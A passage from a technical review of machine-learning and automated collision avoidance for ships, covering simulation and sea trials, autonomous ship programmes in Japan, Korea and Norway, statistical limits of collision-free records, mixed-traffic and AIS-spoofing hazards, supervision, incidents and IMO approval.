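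For other vessels, the check extends both courses in straight lines and blocks the heading if a collision would follow within a set time. The paper gives five control steps as an example of this limit. The real vessel received one command per second, so five steps would be five seconds, or 26 metres at 10 knots. The check also blocks headings that would cross a coastline or pass too close to one. The blocking roughly halved the training the policy needed. The check is a last-moment safeguard, and unlike Krasowski and Althoff's checker, it doesn't take the COLREGs into account.

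To prepare the policy for real water, the researchers varied the current between training voyages:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{current}}=A\,f(t)\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{main}}+\epsilon\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{random}}(t).$$

The program picks a new peak strength $A$ and main direction $\mathbf{d}_{\text{main}}$ for each voyage. The factor $f(t)$ then varies between 0.8 and 1, and the last term adds a small random disturbance. Because the policy is not trained on a single current, the present one has to be inferred from the vessel's recent movement. The researchers also added small errors to the measurements and commands.

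In simulation, the policy reached its goal more often than three alternatives:

| Method | Success on the coastline map | Success on the port map |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with blocked headings | 93% | 90% |
| Policy with a COLREGs reward | 83% | 77% |
| Policy with a reward for avoiding collision courses | 77% | 47% |
| Collision-course planner without learning | 70% | 67% |

The researchers trained each learned method three times and tested each network in ten runs per map. Each percentage therefore appears to come from 30 runs, with 28 successes against 25 on the coastline map and 27 against 23 in the port. Chance could easily produce gaps this small, but the lead over the 47% result is much more convincing.

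Success in the test also did not depend on obeying the COLREGs. A vessel that turned the wrong way in a head-on meeting still succeeded if it missed the other ship and arrived in time. The COLREGs policy may have lost time by following rules that the other policies could ignore.

### What the vessel did at sea

The 17-ton vessel ran at a fixed 10 knots, with an operator in the cabin who could switch to manual control at any time. The coastlines and fixed obstacles followed the simulated maps, so they were at least partly virtual. The policy received data on real ships through AIS. The vessel also had radar and cameras.

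*Sim2Sea* shows recorded tracks in which the vessel reaches its goals smoothly and without a collision. A version trained without the varied currents and errors zigzagged, and one without the history of measurements steered erratically and had collisions. These comparisons suggest that both features help the policy handle a real vessel. The paper doesn't report the success rate of the trials, the number of runs, how many real ships the vessel met, or how often the operator took over.

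The paper calls the policy "predictive", which fits how it handles its own vessel's momentum and drift. The trial couldn't test whether it anticipates other ships half an hour ahead, because the map was only 2,000 metres across. At 10 knots, the vessel would travel 5 nautical miles in 30 minutes, while opposite corners of the map are only 1.5 nautical miles apart. The policy also couldn't make the small changes that Murray and Perera have in mind, because its headings were 20 degrees apart and its speed was fixed.

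For proactive avoidance, the behaviour of other ships is probably the harder part to transfer from simulation. A vessel at 10 knots that responds 20 seconds late ends up about 100 metres from its simulated position. That error could be disastrous in a harbour entrance, but it is much smaller than the 500-metre average error in Murray and Perera's 30-minute forecasts.

### Japan's MEGURI2040 ships

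The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, launched the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 to cope with a shortage of seafarers and reduce accidents. In its best-known early trial, the container ship Suzaku made a 790-kilometre round trip between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay in 2022. According to The Nippon Foundation (2024), the autonomous system was in use for 97.4% of the outward voyage and 99.7% of the return.

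Each leg took about 20 hours, so the system was out of use for roughly half an hour on the way out and four minutes on the way back. The crew overrode it a few times. Half an hour is long enough for several close encounters, and if the crew took over in the most difficult ones, the high percentage of time in use is weak evidence of how the system would have performed alone.

Marine Link reports that the ship made 107 automatic avoidance manoeuvres on the outward leg, or about one every 11 minutes. This shows that the system was active in busy water, but it isn't evidence that the system anticipated conflicts, since a ship that foresaw them half an hour ahead should need fewer such manoeuvres. The ship used deep-learning technology from the Israeli company Orca AI, but that doesn't establish whether a learned model chose the manoeuvres.

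The second stage put four ships into commercial service, as described in The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) and a later update by The Nippon Foundation (2026):

| Ship | Type and gross tonnage | Route | Passed government inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger ferry, 942 | Shin-Okayama to Tonosho, in the Seto Inland Sea | December 2025 |
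| Genbu | New container ship, 5,689 | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops at ports between | January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Cargo ship for vehicles and trailers, 11,413 | Kushiro to Hitachi | March 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship, 749 | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

Two remote operations centres support the ships. The permanent one is at the electronics company Furuno Electric in Nishinomiya, and the other fits in a cargo trailer that can be moved to safety in a disaster. Staff can monitor several ships at once, watch the engines and plan routes.

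The foundation describes the ships as capable of fully automated voyages "without human intervention in designated waters". The project's director, Satoru Kuwahara, gives a more limited account in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026). He says the bridge can be empty when conditions permit, but people stay on board and can step in when traffic is heavy and the risk of collision is much higher, or when the system becomes less stable.

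According to slides by the DFFAS+ Consortium (2022), the companies developing the system, a car reaches "Level 4" automation through its system alone, whereas a ship reaches it through both the system and the way people operate it. The ship's level of automation changes with the sea area and conditions, and people keep a lookout or steer when necessary. This is a sensible way to run a ship, but people may then handle much of the traffic that would best test the system.

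There appear to be no published figures on how often people intervened during the second stage, or how close the ships came to other vessels. The announcements mainly report that the ships passed inspection and entered service. Japan's transport ministry plans to analyse data from all four ships.

### How the Japanese ships choose a manoeuvre

The most detailed public description of the system, as it stood in April 2024, is The Nippon Foundation's *'Hokuren Maru No. 2' (Ro-Ro Vessel Working Group)*. An AI program recognises objects in ordinary and infrared camera images, and another program combines these detections with AIS and other data. A third program uses each ship's position, course and speed to monitor collision risk, and proposes two evasive routes when it detects a possible collision. If the navigator agrees, the ship follows one of them automatically.

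The image recognition is described as AI, but the description doesn't mention the route program learning its decisions. Calculating DCPA and TCPA requires only position, course and speed, and the description mentions no forecasts based on past traffic. In trials from October 2023, the ship made three voyages of roughly 1,600 kilometres each between Hitachi and Kushiro. The crew continued their normal navigation duties while the system proposed routes and steered, according to The Maritime Executive.

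NYK describes a similar division of work in the system for one of its new car carriers. AI handles image recognition, other software analyses the radar targets, and the system then plans and carries out the manoeuvre under crew supervision. The company intends to test it on commercial voyages. The description doesn't show whether the system also uses machine learning for planning.

Before the four MEGURI2040 ships passed inspection, experienced mariners judged their planners in simulation. *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) lists 84 basic scenarios. The own ship meets one target in 13 of them and two targets in 67, and the other four involve one target and a change of direction. Further scenarios place the ship near shallows, fishing boats and shipping lanes, or recreate real traffic and past accidents. The mariners looked at 13 measures,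 including passing distance and how fast the ship turned, and used a bridge simulator when they were still unsure after watching an animated track.

The planners passed all eight evaluations. The experts' grounds for failure included breaking the rules and dangerous manoeuvres, such as steering into the path of a second ship while returning to course after avoiding the first. But the simulations assumed complete and accurate sensor data, and only four of the basic scenarios included a change of direction, which is where a learned forecast should be most useful.

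### Korean ocean crossings

In 2022, the gas carrier Prism Courage sailed from Freeport in Texas through the Panama Canal to Boryeong in South Korea. gCaptain reports that the 299-metre ship covered about 10,800 nautical miles in 33 days, half of them under the control of HiNAS 2.0, a navigation system from the Korean company Avikus. The crew remained on board, and two classification societies, the American Bureau of Shipping and the Korean Register, monitored the voyage in real time.

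Avikus counted about 100 manoeuvres to avoid other ships, or roughly one every 54 miles of autonomous sailing. The Suzaku averaged one every 2 miles. The two companies may define a manoeuvre differently, but the gap suggests that ships meet much less traffic on an ocean crossing than along the Japanese coast. The report gives no passing distances or number of crew interventions, and doesn't identify which half of the voyage was autonomous. Avikus also reported a 7% gain in fuel efficiency, which has no direct bearing on safety.

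HiNAS 2.0 uses AI to recognise weather, waves and nearby ships and to create routes, but it is unclear whether a trained model or an ordinary planner chooses the avoidance manoeuvre. This is also unclear for its successor, HiNAS Control, which follows the COLREGs when avoiding collisions. Avikus calls HiNAS Control a navigation support system and has taken more than 500 orders for it. Avikus (2026) reports that these include orders for 40 ships of the Korean carrier HMM.

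Samsung Heavy Industries, another Korean shipbuilder, had earlier tested its own system on a large container ship that sailed about 1,500 kilometres from Geoje to Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Heavy Industries Successfully Validates Autonomous Navigation Technology Between Geoje and Taiwan* describes the trial, for which the company developed a display for monitoring collision avoidance.

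A longer voyage followed from Oakland in California to Kaohsiung, between 25 August and 6 September 2025. Samsung Heavy Industries' *AI Autonomous Navigation Technology Developed by SHI Successfully Crosses the Pacific* (2025) reports 104 guidance actions and 224 automatic control manoeuvres over about 10,000 kilometres, without crew intervention. The system reassessed the weather every three hours. Eight updates a day for 13 days make 104, so the number of guidance actions probably reflects this timetable and not the traffic.

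The results concern fuel and punctual arrival. The system can also steer to avoid collisions, but the company doesn't report how many of the 224 manoeuvres were made to avoid other ships, so the crossing offers almost no evidence about collision avoidance. The company calls the system AI, but that doesn't show that it learned how to avoid ships.

### Norway's coastal ships

The Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric container ship, carries fertiliser from a factory at Porsgrunn to the nearby port of Brevik in southern Norway. Its builders intended it to sail without a crew. Kongsberg, the Norwegian company that supplies its technology, reported that the crew had fallen from five to three and would soon fall to two, but that the law still required people on the bridge at all times. Staff at a remote operations centre in Horten monitor the ship and can take control.

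The gradual reduction in crew is evidence of growing trust, but it doesn't measure how well the ship avoids collisions without help. Kongsberg also says that machine learning "trains the ship", which could refer equally to choosing manoeuvres or to recognising objects.

The electric barge Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, is at a similar stage. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* reports that in July 2026 it still carried two people while awaiting final approval. Supervisors on shore are starting to look after more ships at once. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a project that was approved in July 2025 to operate one vessel from shore, and in October to operate two per operator. A trial with three began in February 2026.

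Short, fixed routes like these would suit Murray and Perera's forecasting framework, because each ship needs only one set of regional models. But ships in a narrow fjord often meet when they are well under 8 miles apart, which leaves little time to act early. Researchers could run the forecaster on such a ship without letting it steer, to find out how often its warnings would have come early enough.

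### An empty bridge in the open ocean

In June 2026, Avikus, its parent group's shipyard, ABS and the shipowner Polaris Shipping announced a study of leaving the bridge of a 325,000-ton ore carrier empty, but only in low-risk conditions such as open ocean with little traffic. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that Polaris will use the ship's operating data and the crew's response times to set the limits.

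The Maritime Executive's *ABS, Polaris Shipping, HHI & AVIKUS Sign Agreement for Unmanned Bridge* describes a design study, so there are no interventions or avoidance results to report yet. The study is due to end in a technical publication, and ABS will review the safety of the concept. The announcement doesn't specify whether the system would choose its manoeuvres with a learned model.

Forecasts could be useful here even if they were used only to warn an officer. Suppose the officer needs ten minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each will close 5 nautical miles in that time, so calling the officer only when a target came within 5 nautical miles would leave no time to act. A warning 30 minutes before the ships met would leave 20 minutes.

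In the open ocean, though, most ships hold a steady course for hours, so a straight-line forecast may provide that warning just as well. Ships are likely to sail without an officer on the bridge there first, because the plan is to have one on the bridge near a coast, where learned prediction would add more.

### What a voyage without a collision can prove

A collision is so rare that one would not expect to see any during a short trial, even with a rather unsafe system. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of having none in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

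$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

For the voyages above, this gives very weak limits:

| Record without a collision | Hours | Rate the record can rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suzaku, both legs | 40 | More than one collision every 13 hours |
| Prism Courage, autonomous half | About 400 | More than one every 5.5 days |
| Four ships for a year, at 5,000 hours each | 20,000 | More than one every 16 months of service per ship |

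The last row is hypothetical, and no shipowner would accept any of these rates. Comparing them with crewed ships requires a collision rate per hour under way. Accident statistics often count collisions per year or per ship instead, and the rate depends on the waters, the type of ship and whether minor contacts count. Suppose a crewed ship has one collision in 100 years of service and is under way for 5,000 hours a year, which gives one collision in 500,000 hours. It would take 1.5 million hours without a collision, or 75 years with four ships, to show with 95% confidence that an autonomous system's rate was no higher. If crewed ships instead have one collision in 50 years or in 200, the requirement halves or doubles.

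This test is also hard to pass. A system as safe as the crewed ships would have only a 5% chance of completing 1.5 million hours without a collision, because the crewed ships average three collisions in that time. A system ten times safer would have a 74% chance. Regulators could allow some collisions, but the test would then need even more hours.

If all 500 systems that Avikus has sold were in service, they would collect 1.5 million hours in about seven months. But officers supervise these ships, so a clean record would reflect the officer and the system together. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that test data suggest AI watchkeeping aids can reduce the risk of collision. That would be a good reason to install them, but it would not show that they could keep watch safely without an officer.

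The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. A thousand hours in the mid-Pacific can't replace a thousand in Tokyo Bay, and a newly trained policy may behave differently from the one tested. Developers should therefore report hours separately by type of water and software version, along with the number of encounters. For example, 107 avoidance manoeuvres without a collision give an upper bound of about 3% on the collision risk per manoeuvre, assuming they are independent.

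### Measuring what happens more often

Interventions are common enough to measure in a short trial. If a crew took over three times in 40 hours, the best estimate would be one intervention every 13 hours, with a 95% upper bound of about one every five hours. The reason for each intervention would matter as much as the number. An officer may take over because the system is about to hit something, or because they dislike how close it is passing. Researchers could rerun each recorded situation in a simulator without the intervention to see what the system would have done, although they would have to guess how the other crews would have reacted.

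Testing forecasts would yield far more data. A ship can run a forecaster in the background while an officer steers, store each prediction, and check it 30 minutes later against where the target went. With 20 targets an hour, 40 hours would give 800 forecasts. If 5% of them had dangerously large errors, the trial could estimate that share to within about 1.5 percentage points, or less precisely if the same ships appeared repeatedly. The officer on watch could forecast some of the same targets to provide the missing comparison with human anticipation.

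A background trial can't show whether acting early prevents encounters, because the system never changes the ship's course. To test this, the ship could use the proactive planner on some voyages and an ordinary collision avoidance system on others, chosen at random. The ordinary system might make an avoidance manoeuvre every 11 minutes, as on the Suzaku's outward leg. If the proactive planner made a fifth fewer, about 66 hours of sailing with each system would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Manoeuvres tend to come in clusters, so a real trial would need to be longer, but it would still take weeks or months instead of decades.

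As in the simulated comparison, researchers would have to count the planner's early changes and record how closely other ships passed. A third group of voyages could use the early planner with straight-line forecasts. The coastal route of the Hokuren Maru No. 2 might suit the trial well because it is long enough for early action and passes through areas crowded with fishing boats.

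## Hazards in mixed traffic

When a ship changes course or speed early, it changes the situation for nearby ships, whose crews or programs may then do something its forecast didn't include. A trial with one autonomous ship can miss some of these hazards, because they arise only when two early-acting ships meet or once such ships are common.

### Changes too small to notice

In the 15-knot crossing from the earlier sections, an 11-degree turn half an hour ahead is enough for a one-mile pass. An officer on the other ship, more than ten miles away, will hardly see the turn by eye. Radar will show it as a larger DCPA, but not precisely. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) point out in *COLREG 2* that the IMO standard for automatic radar plotting requires a DCPA accurate to 0.3 miles with 95% probability, and that movements of either ship can make it much less accurate.

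Two such readings can therefore differ by about 0.4 miles through measurement error alone. A change in DCPA from zero to one mile is large enough to distinguish from this error, but the 5-degree turn in the first section's crossing only raised DCPA from 1 mile to 1.4. An officer who misses the change may manoeuvre to avoid a conflict that no longer exists.

One sign of this is a target that changes course or speed within a few minutes of the own ship's early change. Some targets will do so by chance, so the operator should compare how often this happens with how often similar ships changed course or speed when the own ship held steady.

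Larger turns soon become impractical as a remedy. Weber and colleagues advise a give-way ship in a crossing to turn until its bow points behind the other ship. They found that one commercial program often turned less, just enough to keep the other ship out of a zone around its own. At half an hour's distance in the 15-knot crossing, the other ship is 45 degrees off the bow, so following their advice would require a turn four times as large as needed. Announcing the change by radio would be more practical, although in busy water a call for every small adjustment would soon become a nuisance.

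### Two ships that cancel each other's changes

Suppose both ships in the 15-knot crossing have the same proactive system. Each forecasts that the other will hold its speed, because ships in the records usually did, and each slows by 2.6 knots to pass a mile behind the other. They are still on a collision course. If both systems need six minutes to recognise this and then apply the same remedy, the crossing develops as follows:

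| Time | Speed of both ships | Distance between them | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, before any change | 15 knots | 10.6 miles | 30 min |
| Start, after both slow | 12.4 knots | 10.6 miles | 36 min |
| 6 min, after both slow again | 9.9 knots | 8.9 miles | 38 min |
| 12 min | 9.9 knots | 7.5 miles | 32 min |

Each ship has slowed by five knots with no benefit. The time to collision is also longer than at the start, so a system that switches to its encounter planner only when the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) falls below a threshold would keep making small changes. A range limit would stop these changes at 8 miles.

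Turning to starboard works better than slowing for avoiding a collision. If both ships turn 11 degrees to starboard at the start, their course changes add up and they pass two miles apart. But if one turns and the other slows by 2.6 knots, they pass within 0.2 miles, so the manoeuvre depends on both ships following the same convention.

Another option is to let only the ship that would have to give way act early. Both systems can usually work out which ship that is, but they may disagree when a meeting is on the border between head-on and crossing. Having each ship wait a random time before acting, as some computer networks do to stop two machines from transmitting at once, would help less. If the wait were up to five minutes and each ship needed two minutes to detect the other's change, the second ship would still act before detecting the first's change 64% of the time.

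The problem will be rare at first. If a tenth of ships act early and ships meet at random, only 1% of meetings will involve two that act early, but if half do, the share rises to 25%. Experience with the first few ships in service therefore can't show that the hazard is small. Crewed ships may also cause some of these cases if their officers act as early as Murray and Perera suppose. However, most navigators surveyed by Zarzycki and colleagues preferred to wait until the other ship was about 4 miles away.

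### Programs with different thresholds

Weber and colleagues ran the most relevant simulations, using two programs, in a study for Lighthouse, a Swedish maritime research organisation. Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) normally suggests a manoeuvre for an officer to approve, but here the researchers mostly let it carry out its suggestions. AIM acts when another ship is due to enter a safety zone within a set time. SHIPMAN, a simpler program from the company SEAMADE, acts at a set distance.

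The researchers first varied one setting at a time. With time limits of 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes, AIM suggested different manoeuvres for the same ship in the same traffic, not just larger versions of one turn. An officer who had seen one AIM ship handle a crossing therefore could not count on another to do the same.

The settings also determine which ship moves first. For ships crossing at right angles at 20 and 14.5 knots, a limit of 18 minutes corresponds to 7.4 miles, and a limit of 12 minutes to 4.9 miles. SHIPMAN's setting for crossings was 30 ship lengths, which is only 2.7 miles for a 169-metre container ship. If the stand-on ship has the longer limit, it may manoeuvre before the give-way ship's program starts to act.

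In AIM's overtaking tests, the ship being overtaken should have held its course and speed, but it never did, because the overtaking ship came too close to its safety zone. In one run, the two ships kept recalculating and finally passed at close range.

AIM also kept no record of the situation that had caused its last manoeuvre. It treated each new route as the ship's plan and checked it for conflicts. In one encounter between three ships, the first ship's program detected a crossing in which the ship had to give way, while the second's detected no conflict because its new route already avoided the other ships. Both ships then turned at about the same time, which triggered further calculations. Weber and colleagues warn that such a loop may never produce a solution.

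The main comparison used three-ship situations at Anholt, Fehmarn and Halland, in the waters around Denmark, Sweden and Germany. In one set of runs, AIM controlled all the ships, with limits of 12 or 18 minutes and small or large safety zones. Another set, at Halland, combined AIM and SHIPMAN in six ways. Human navigators had handled the same three situations in an earlier project, and their tracks were orderly. Many of the automatic tracks were erratic, though some settings gave tidy tracks similar to the human ones.

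This is good evidence that settings matter, particularly as the water was calm and the ships' data nearly perfect. It is weaker evidence that people do better than programs in general, because the researchers judged the tracks by eye and AIM was an unfinished product that its maker didn't intend for automatic use. AIM once turned a stand-on ship to port while labelling the manoeuvre as contrary to the COLREGs. The study also didn't test crewed and autonomous ships together, which Weber and colleagues recommend as a next step.

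"Proactive collision avoidance for autonomous ships using machine learning to emulate situation awareness" calls for common standards for all autonomous ships. A shared threshold would prevent the stand-on ship from moving first, but it would also make two similar ships act at the same moment and cancel each other's changes, as in the example above. A standard therefore needs to specify which ship acts as well as when. Fixed numbers would also be too rigid for changing traffic and weather.

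The University of York warns that unpredictable AI can make highly connected systems brittle, and mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices. Ships react over minutes, so people have more time to interrupt a chain of reactions than they did during the crash.

### When autonomous ships change the traffic

A forecasting model trained on records from before autonomous ships were common will predict ships' movements from how crews behaved then. If a target now slows by 2.6 knots half an hour before a crossing, it will end up 1.3 nautical miles (2.4 kilometres) short of the position forecast at full speed. That is almost five times the average error in Murray and Perera's study.

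An operator who monitors only the average error could miss this for a long time. If a tenth of ships were autonomous and a third of those made such a change in any half hour, about 3% of forecasts would be wrong by 2.4 kilometres. The mean error would rise only from 500 to about 565 metres, and the 95th percentile would change little. It would be better to track the errors separately for autonomous ships, but the operator would need to know which ships are autonomous.

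Retraining on newer records is the natural remedy, but it can teach the model a false pattern. If many ships have slowed before a junction to avoid crossing traffic, the model may learn that ships slow there. It will then forecast that the next target will slow too, and the own ship will do nothing. The target's system may forecast the same of the own ship. If so, neither ship acts, whereas both acted in the earlier example.

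AIS records do little to help a model distinguish a ship's habitual movements from its reactions to other ships. At the busy Anholt junction, Weber and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell which ship had turned in response to which other.

Autonomous ships could store the reason for each early change, and developers could remove or label those stretches in the training data. That would cover only ships whose owners share their logs. It also wouldn't capture changes in how crews behave, for instance if officers learn that autonomous ships nearly always make room and begin to rely on it.

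### False positions and silent ships

On 17 June 2025, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided in the Gulf of Oman while interference with satellite navigation was displacing the AIS positions of many ships in the region. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, so the interference may not have caused it. But any system relying on AIS to forecast ship movements there would have received false tracks.

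Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals with noise, so a ship's receiver loses its position or reports a wrong one. Spoofing imitates those signals, or AIS messages, to make a ship appear somewhere else or to show a ship that doesn't exist. Because AIS broadcasts the position from the ship's own receiver, nearby ships also receive any false position.

A small position error can hide a collision. In the 15-knot crossing, if AIS places the target 1.4 miles behind its true position, the computer will show a safe one-mile pass when the ships are going to collide. A shift in the other direction can make the own ship steer away from a target that was never a danger, possibly into the path of another.

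Radar can be used to check AIS positions because it does not depend on satellites. If one target's echo lies far from its AIS position, that target's AIS data is probably wrong. If all the echoes are displaced by the same amount, the own ship's position is more likely at fault. A cautious system would make an early change only when radar and AIS agree. In dense traffic, however, a program may match an AIS report to the wrong echo.

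The forecaster has no AIS data for ships that switch AIS off or small craft that never had it, so the own ship has to rely on conventional collision avoidance for both. False tracks can also get into the training records. Deleting impossible speeds removes sudden jumps of many miles, but it would miss a spoofed track that drifts slowly away from the real one.

A collision avoidance program can apply the wrong rule even when its AIS data is accurate. Weber and colleagues explain that the COLREGs depend on a ship's heading, while many programs use its course over the ground, which includes drift. In a current, a program may therefore mistake a head-on meeting for a crossing. AIS also transmits heading, so designers can avoid this error if the ship's compass data is correct.

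### Supervising an early manoeuvre

An early manoeuvre gives a supervisor more time, but the reason for it is harder to see. The hardest case is when a target is still on course to pass safely but the system expects it to turn. The supervisor's screen then shows the own ship slowing down for no apparent reason, as it might if the system had failed.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tested a way of explaining such decisions. Their program compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. They used the scenario-based planner by Johansen and colleagues. If $f(\tau)$ is one of the costs that this planner adds up for a track $\tau$, the explanation uses the cost on which the proposed track $\tau^*$ improves most over the alternative $\tau'$:

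$$f_{\text{exp}}=\arg\min_f\,\big[f(\tau^*)-f(\tau')\big].$$

For example, slowing down might have a collision penalty of 2 and a delay penalty of 3, while carrying on has a collision penalty of 9 and no delay penalty. The largest improvement from slowing down is in collision risk, so the program fills in a short text comparing the passing distances for the two options.

Four experienced officers with management-level certificates each watched four simulated situations on video, two with a single target and two with several. They could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the manoeuvre, and then answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10. They generally found the explanations useful for understanding the planner and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that the information was sufficient for their decision, and their answers indicated that reading it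 added to their workload. One officer largely ignored the information in the first situation because the track was clear enough.

The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came when two ships approached head-on, and the officers wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREGs rule. The explanation may have helped them see what they disagreed with, but the study can't show that it improved their decisions, because nobody judged the same situations without explanations. Jose and colleagues also caution that the officers may have liked the display partly because it was new.

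An early change would be harder to explain. The simulated targets sailed in straight lines, and the method takes their predicted tracks as given. A supervisor would also need to know why the system expects another ship to turn, perhaps from a display of earlier ships on the same route. One officer thought the options that reduced speed were unnecessary because ships rarely slow down to avoid others, which agrees with the Norwegian AIS records. This view suggests that supervisors may distrust the gentle slowdowns that a proactive system would often make.

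Cancelling a manoeuvre halfway is also risky. If the supervisor restores full speed ten minutes after the own ship slowed in the 15-knot crossing, the ships will be 7.4 miles from each other and on course to pass 0.3 miles apart. The own ship may then have to make a proper give-way turn. The display should therefore show the effect of cancelling as well as the reason for the manoeuvre.

Supervisors ashore may be watching other ships too. Krogness describes a Norwegian system whose screens normally show only the most critical information about each vessel. When a vessel needs help, the system alerts the crew and shows them a full view of it. If several need help at once, another crew takes over some of them. If each of three ships needs ten minutes of attention an hour at random times, two or more will need it at once about 7% of the time. Fog or jamming could affect all three together, and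 the second crew would then take over a ship whose last half hour they hadn't followed.

### What seafarers report about new technology

The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, runs the STEER project with Lloyd's Register Foundation to find out how technology affects seafarers. The project's first report is *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward*. According to The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026), seafarers complained of too many alarms, interfaces that differ between systems, poor support, too little time to learn the equipment, and designs that do not suit the way work on board is actually done. They did not object to new technology as such.

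The number of alarms is a particular concern for early action. A system with a range of 15 miles instead of 5 covers nine times the area, so in evenly spread traffic it would have nine times as many ships to warn about. The Nautical Institute's *STEER Project* (2026) adds that crews with AI route advice still have to assess its accuracy. An officer can hardly judge a forecast's accuracy unless the system also shows how its earlier forecasts turned out.

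The project also reviewed 471 maritime casualties between 2005 and 2025. Technology was the direct cause in 35 of them, and safety management had failed in 89% of those. Misused, misunderstood or ignored systems were more common than broken hardware. These figures fit the project's view that technology often shifts risk instead of removing it, but they are weak evidence about autonomous navigation, which hardly existed for most of that period.

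### Collisions involving uncrewed vessels

The clearest investigated case is a collision on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024. An uncrewed research vessel less than 5 metres long, operated by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), became caught in the propeller pod of a 45-foot recreational boat. One person suffered a minor injury. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

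The vessel was holding its position automatically, returning to a preset point whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. It could not assess traffic or decide to avoid anything. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, it could not sound a warning, and the radar and AIS sets typical of local pleasure boats were unlikely to detect it. A remote pilot on shore was monitoring it too passively for the conditions.

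The failures here were in lookout, visibility and supervision. The vessel made no forecasts or avoidance decisions, and the findings do not indicate a failure of its position control. The NTSB recommended national standards for such vessels and told NOAA to match its monitoring to what each vessel can do by itself. A proactive system might have moved the vessel out of the way, but only if its sensors had detected the boat.

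In a second collision, on 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend, with six people on board, struck and sank the 4.58-metre survey vessel X18 in a wind farm off eastern England. Nobody was hurt. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) gives the facts but not yet the causes, so it is too early to blame prediction, decision or control. The investigators considered whether the two vessels were visible to each other and could communicate.

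*Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from the confidential incident-reporting programme CHIRP, describes a very similar accident, possibly the same one. The crewed vessel was reportedly heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew didn't see the low craft ahead.

Two other incidents had more to do with human planning. In CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number* of yachts, an uncrewed vessel and its support boat left a fuelling jetty as sailing boats were crowding into the harbour, and neither had room to manoeuvre. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes a survey vessel that capsized after commercial pressure led its operators to extend the mission despite worsening weather.

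None of these accounts describes a learned forecaster or an early manoeuvre, so they offer no direct evidence of how dangerous either would be. They do show that a small uncrewed craft can be a hazard simply because nobody else sees it. Large autonomous cargo ships won't have that problem, but they will have to avoid such craft.

### The comparison with tired or distracted crews

Supporters of automation reply that crews also cause collisions, and recent investigations offer many examples. MAIB's *Collision between the crude oil tanker Apache and the stern trawler Serinah* (2026), about an accident off Scotland, concludes that trained, experienced mariners on the tanker did not follow the COLREGs. Five people died in 2023 when two cargo ships collided in the German Bight, and MAIB's *Polesie/Verity report published* states that neither ship had applied the rules diligently. In March 2025,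 the container ship Solong hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate. According to gCaptain, an interim report found that neither bridge had a dedicated lookout.

Marine Link cites such cases in an April 2026 article on "digital watchkeepers", which features Robosys's software. The article also quotes MAIB's finding that significant collisions between merchant ships show no sign of decreasing. A computer doesn't fall asleep or leave the bridge, so a system that keeps watch alongside an officer could well prevent some of these accidents.

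The Solong's collision with an anchored tanker is a strong argument for a second lookout but a weaker one for learned anticipation, because a straight-line calculation and a working alarm would have been enough to warn the ship. Accident reports also omit the collisions that alert crews prevented, including those where an officer compensated for another ship's mistake. Replacing the crew would remove that protection along with the crew's lapses.

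Early mistakes leave ships time to recover. If two ships make changes that cancel each other out at 10 miles, they still have about half an hour to apply the ordinary rules, so the usual result should be delay rather than damage. But the encounter planner must work independently of the early planner to serve as a backup. If both use the same spoofed AIS position, they will make the same mistake. The encounter planner therefore needs radar or camera data that can override AIS.

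## Approval of an autonomous navigation system

A shipowner can use an early planner commercially only if the ship's flag state, the country that registers it, accepts that the planner, its backup and the people supervising them are safe together. Since 1 July 2026, IMO's MASS Code has given flag states a common procedure for deciding this. The Code recommends what applicants and governments should do, but it isn't binding. Ships must still comply with the COLREGs and the SOLAS convention.

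The Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) explains. It does not cover passenger ferries such as the Olympia Dream Seto. It also does not cover the small uncrewed craft in the collisions described in the previous section, although IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

### From concept of operations to certificate

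The applicant first writes a concept of operations, which describes the ship, its autonomous functions and the people who will supervise them. All later steps build on this document. For a ship that avoids others early, the document should state how far ahead the system forecasts, how large a change the system may make, and at what range it stops making small changes.

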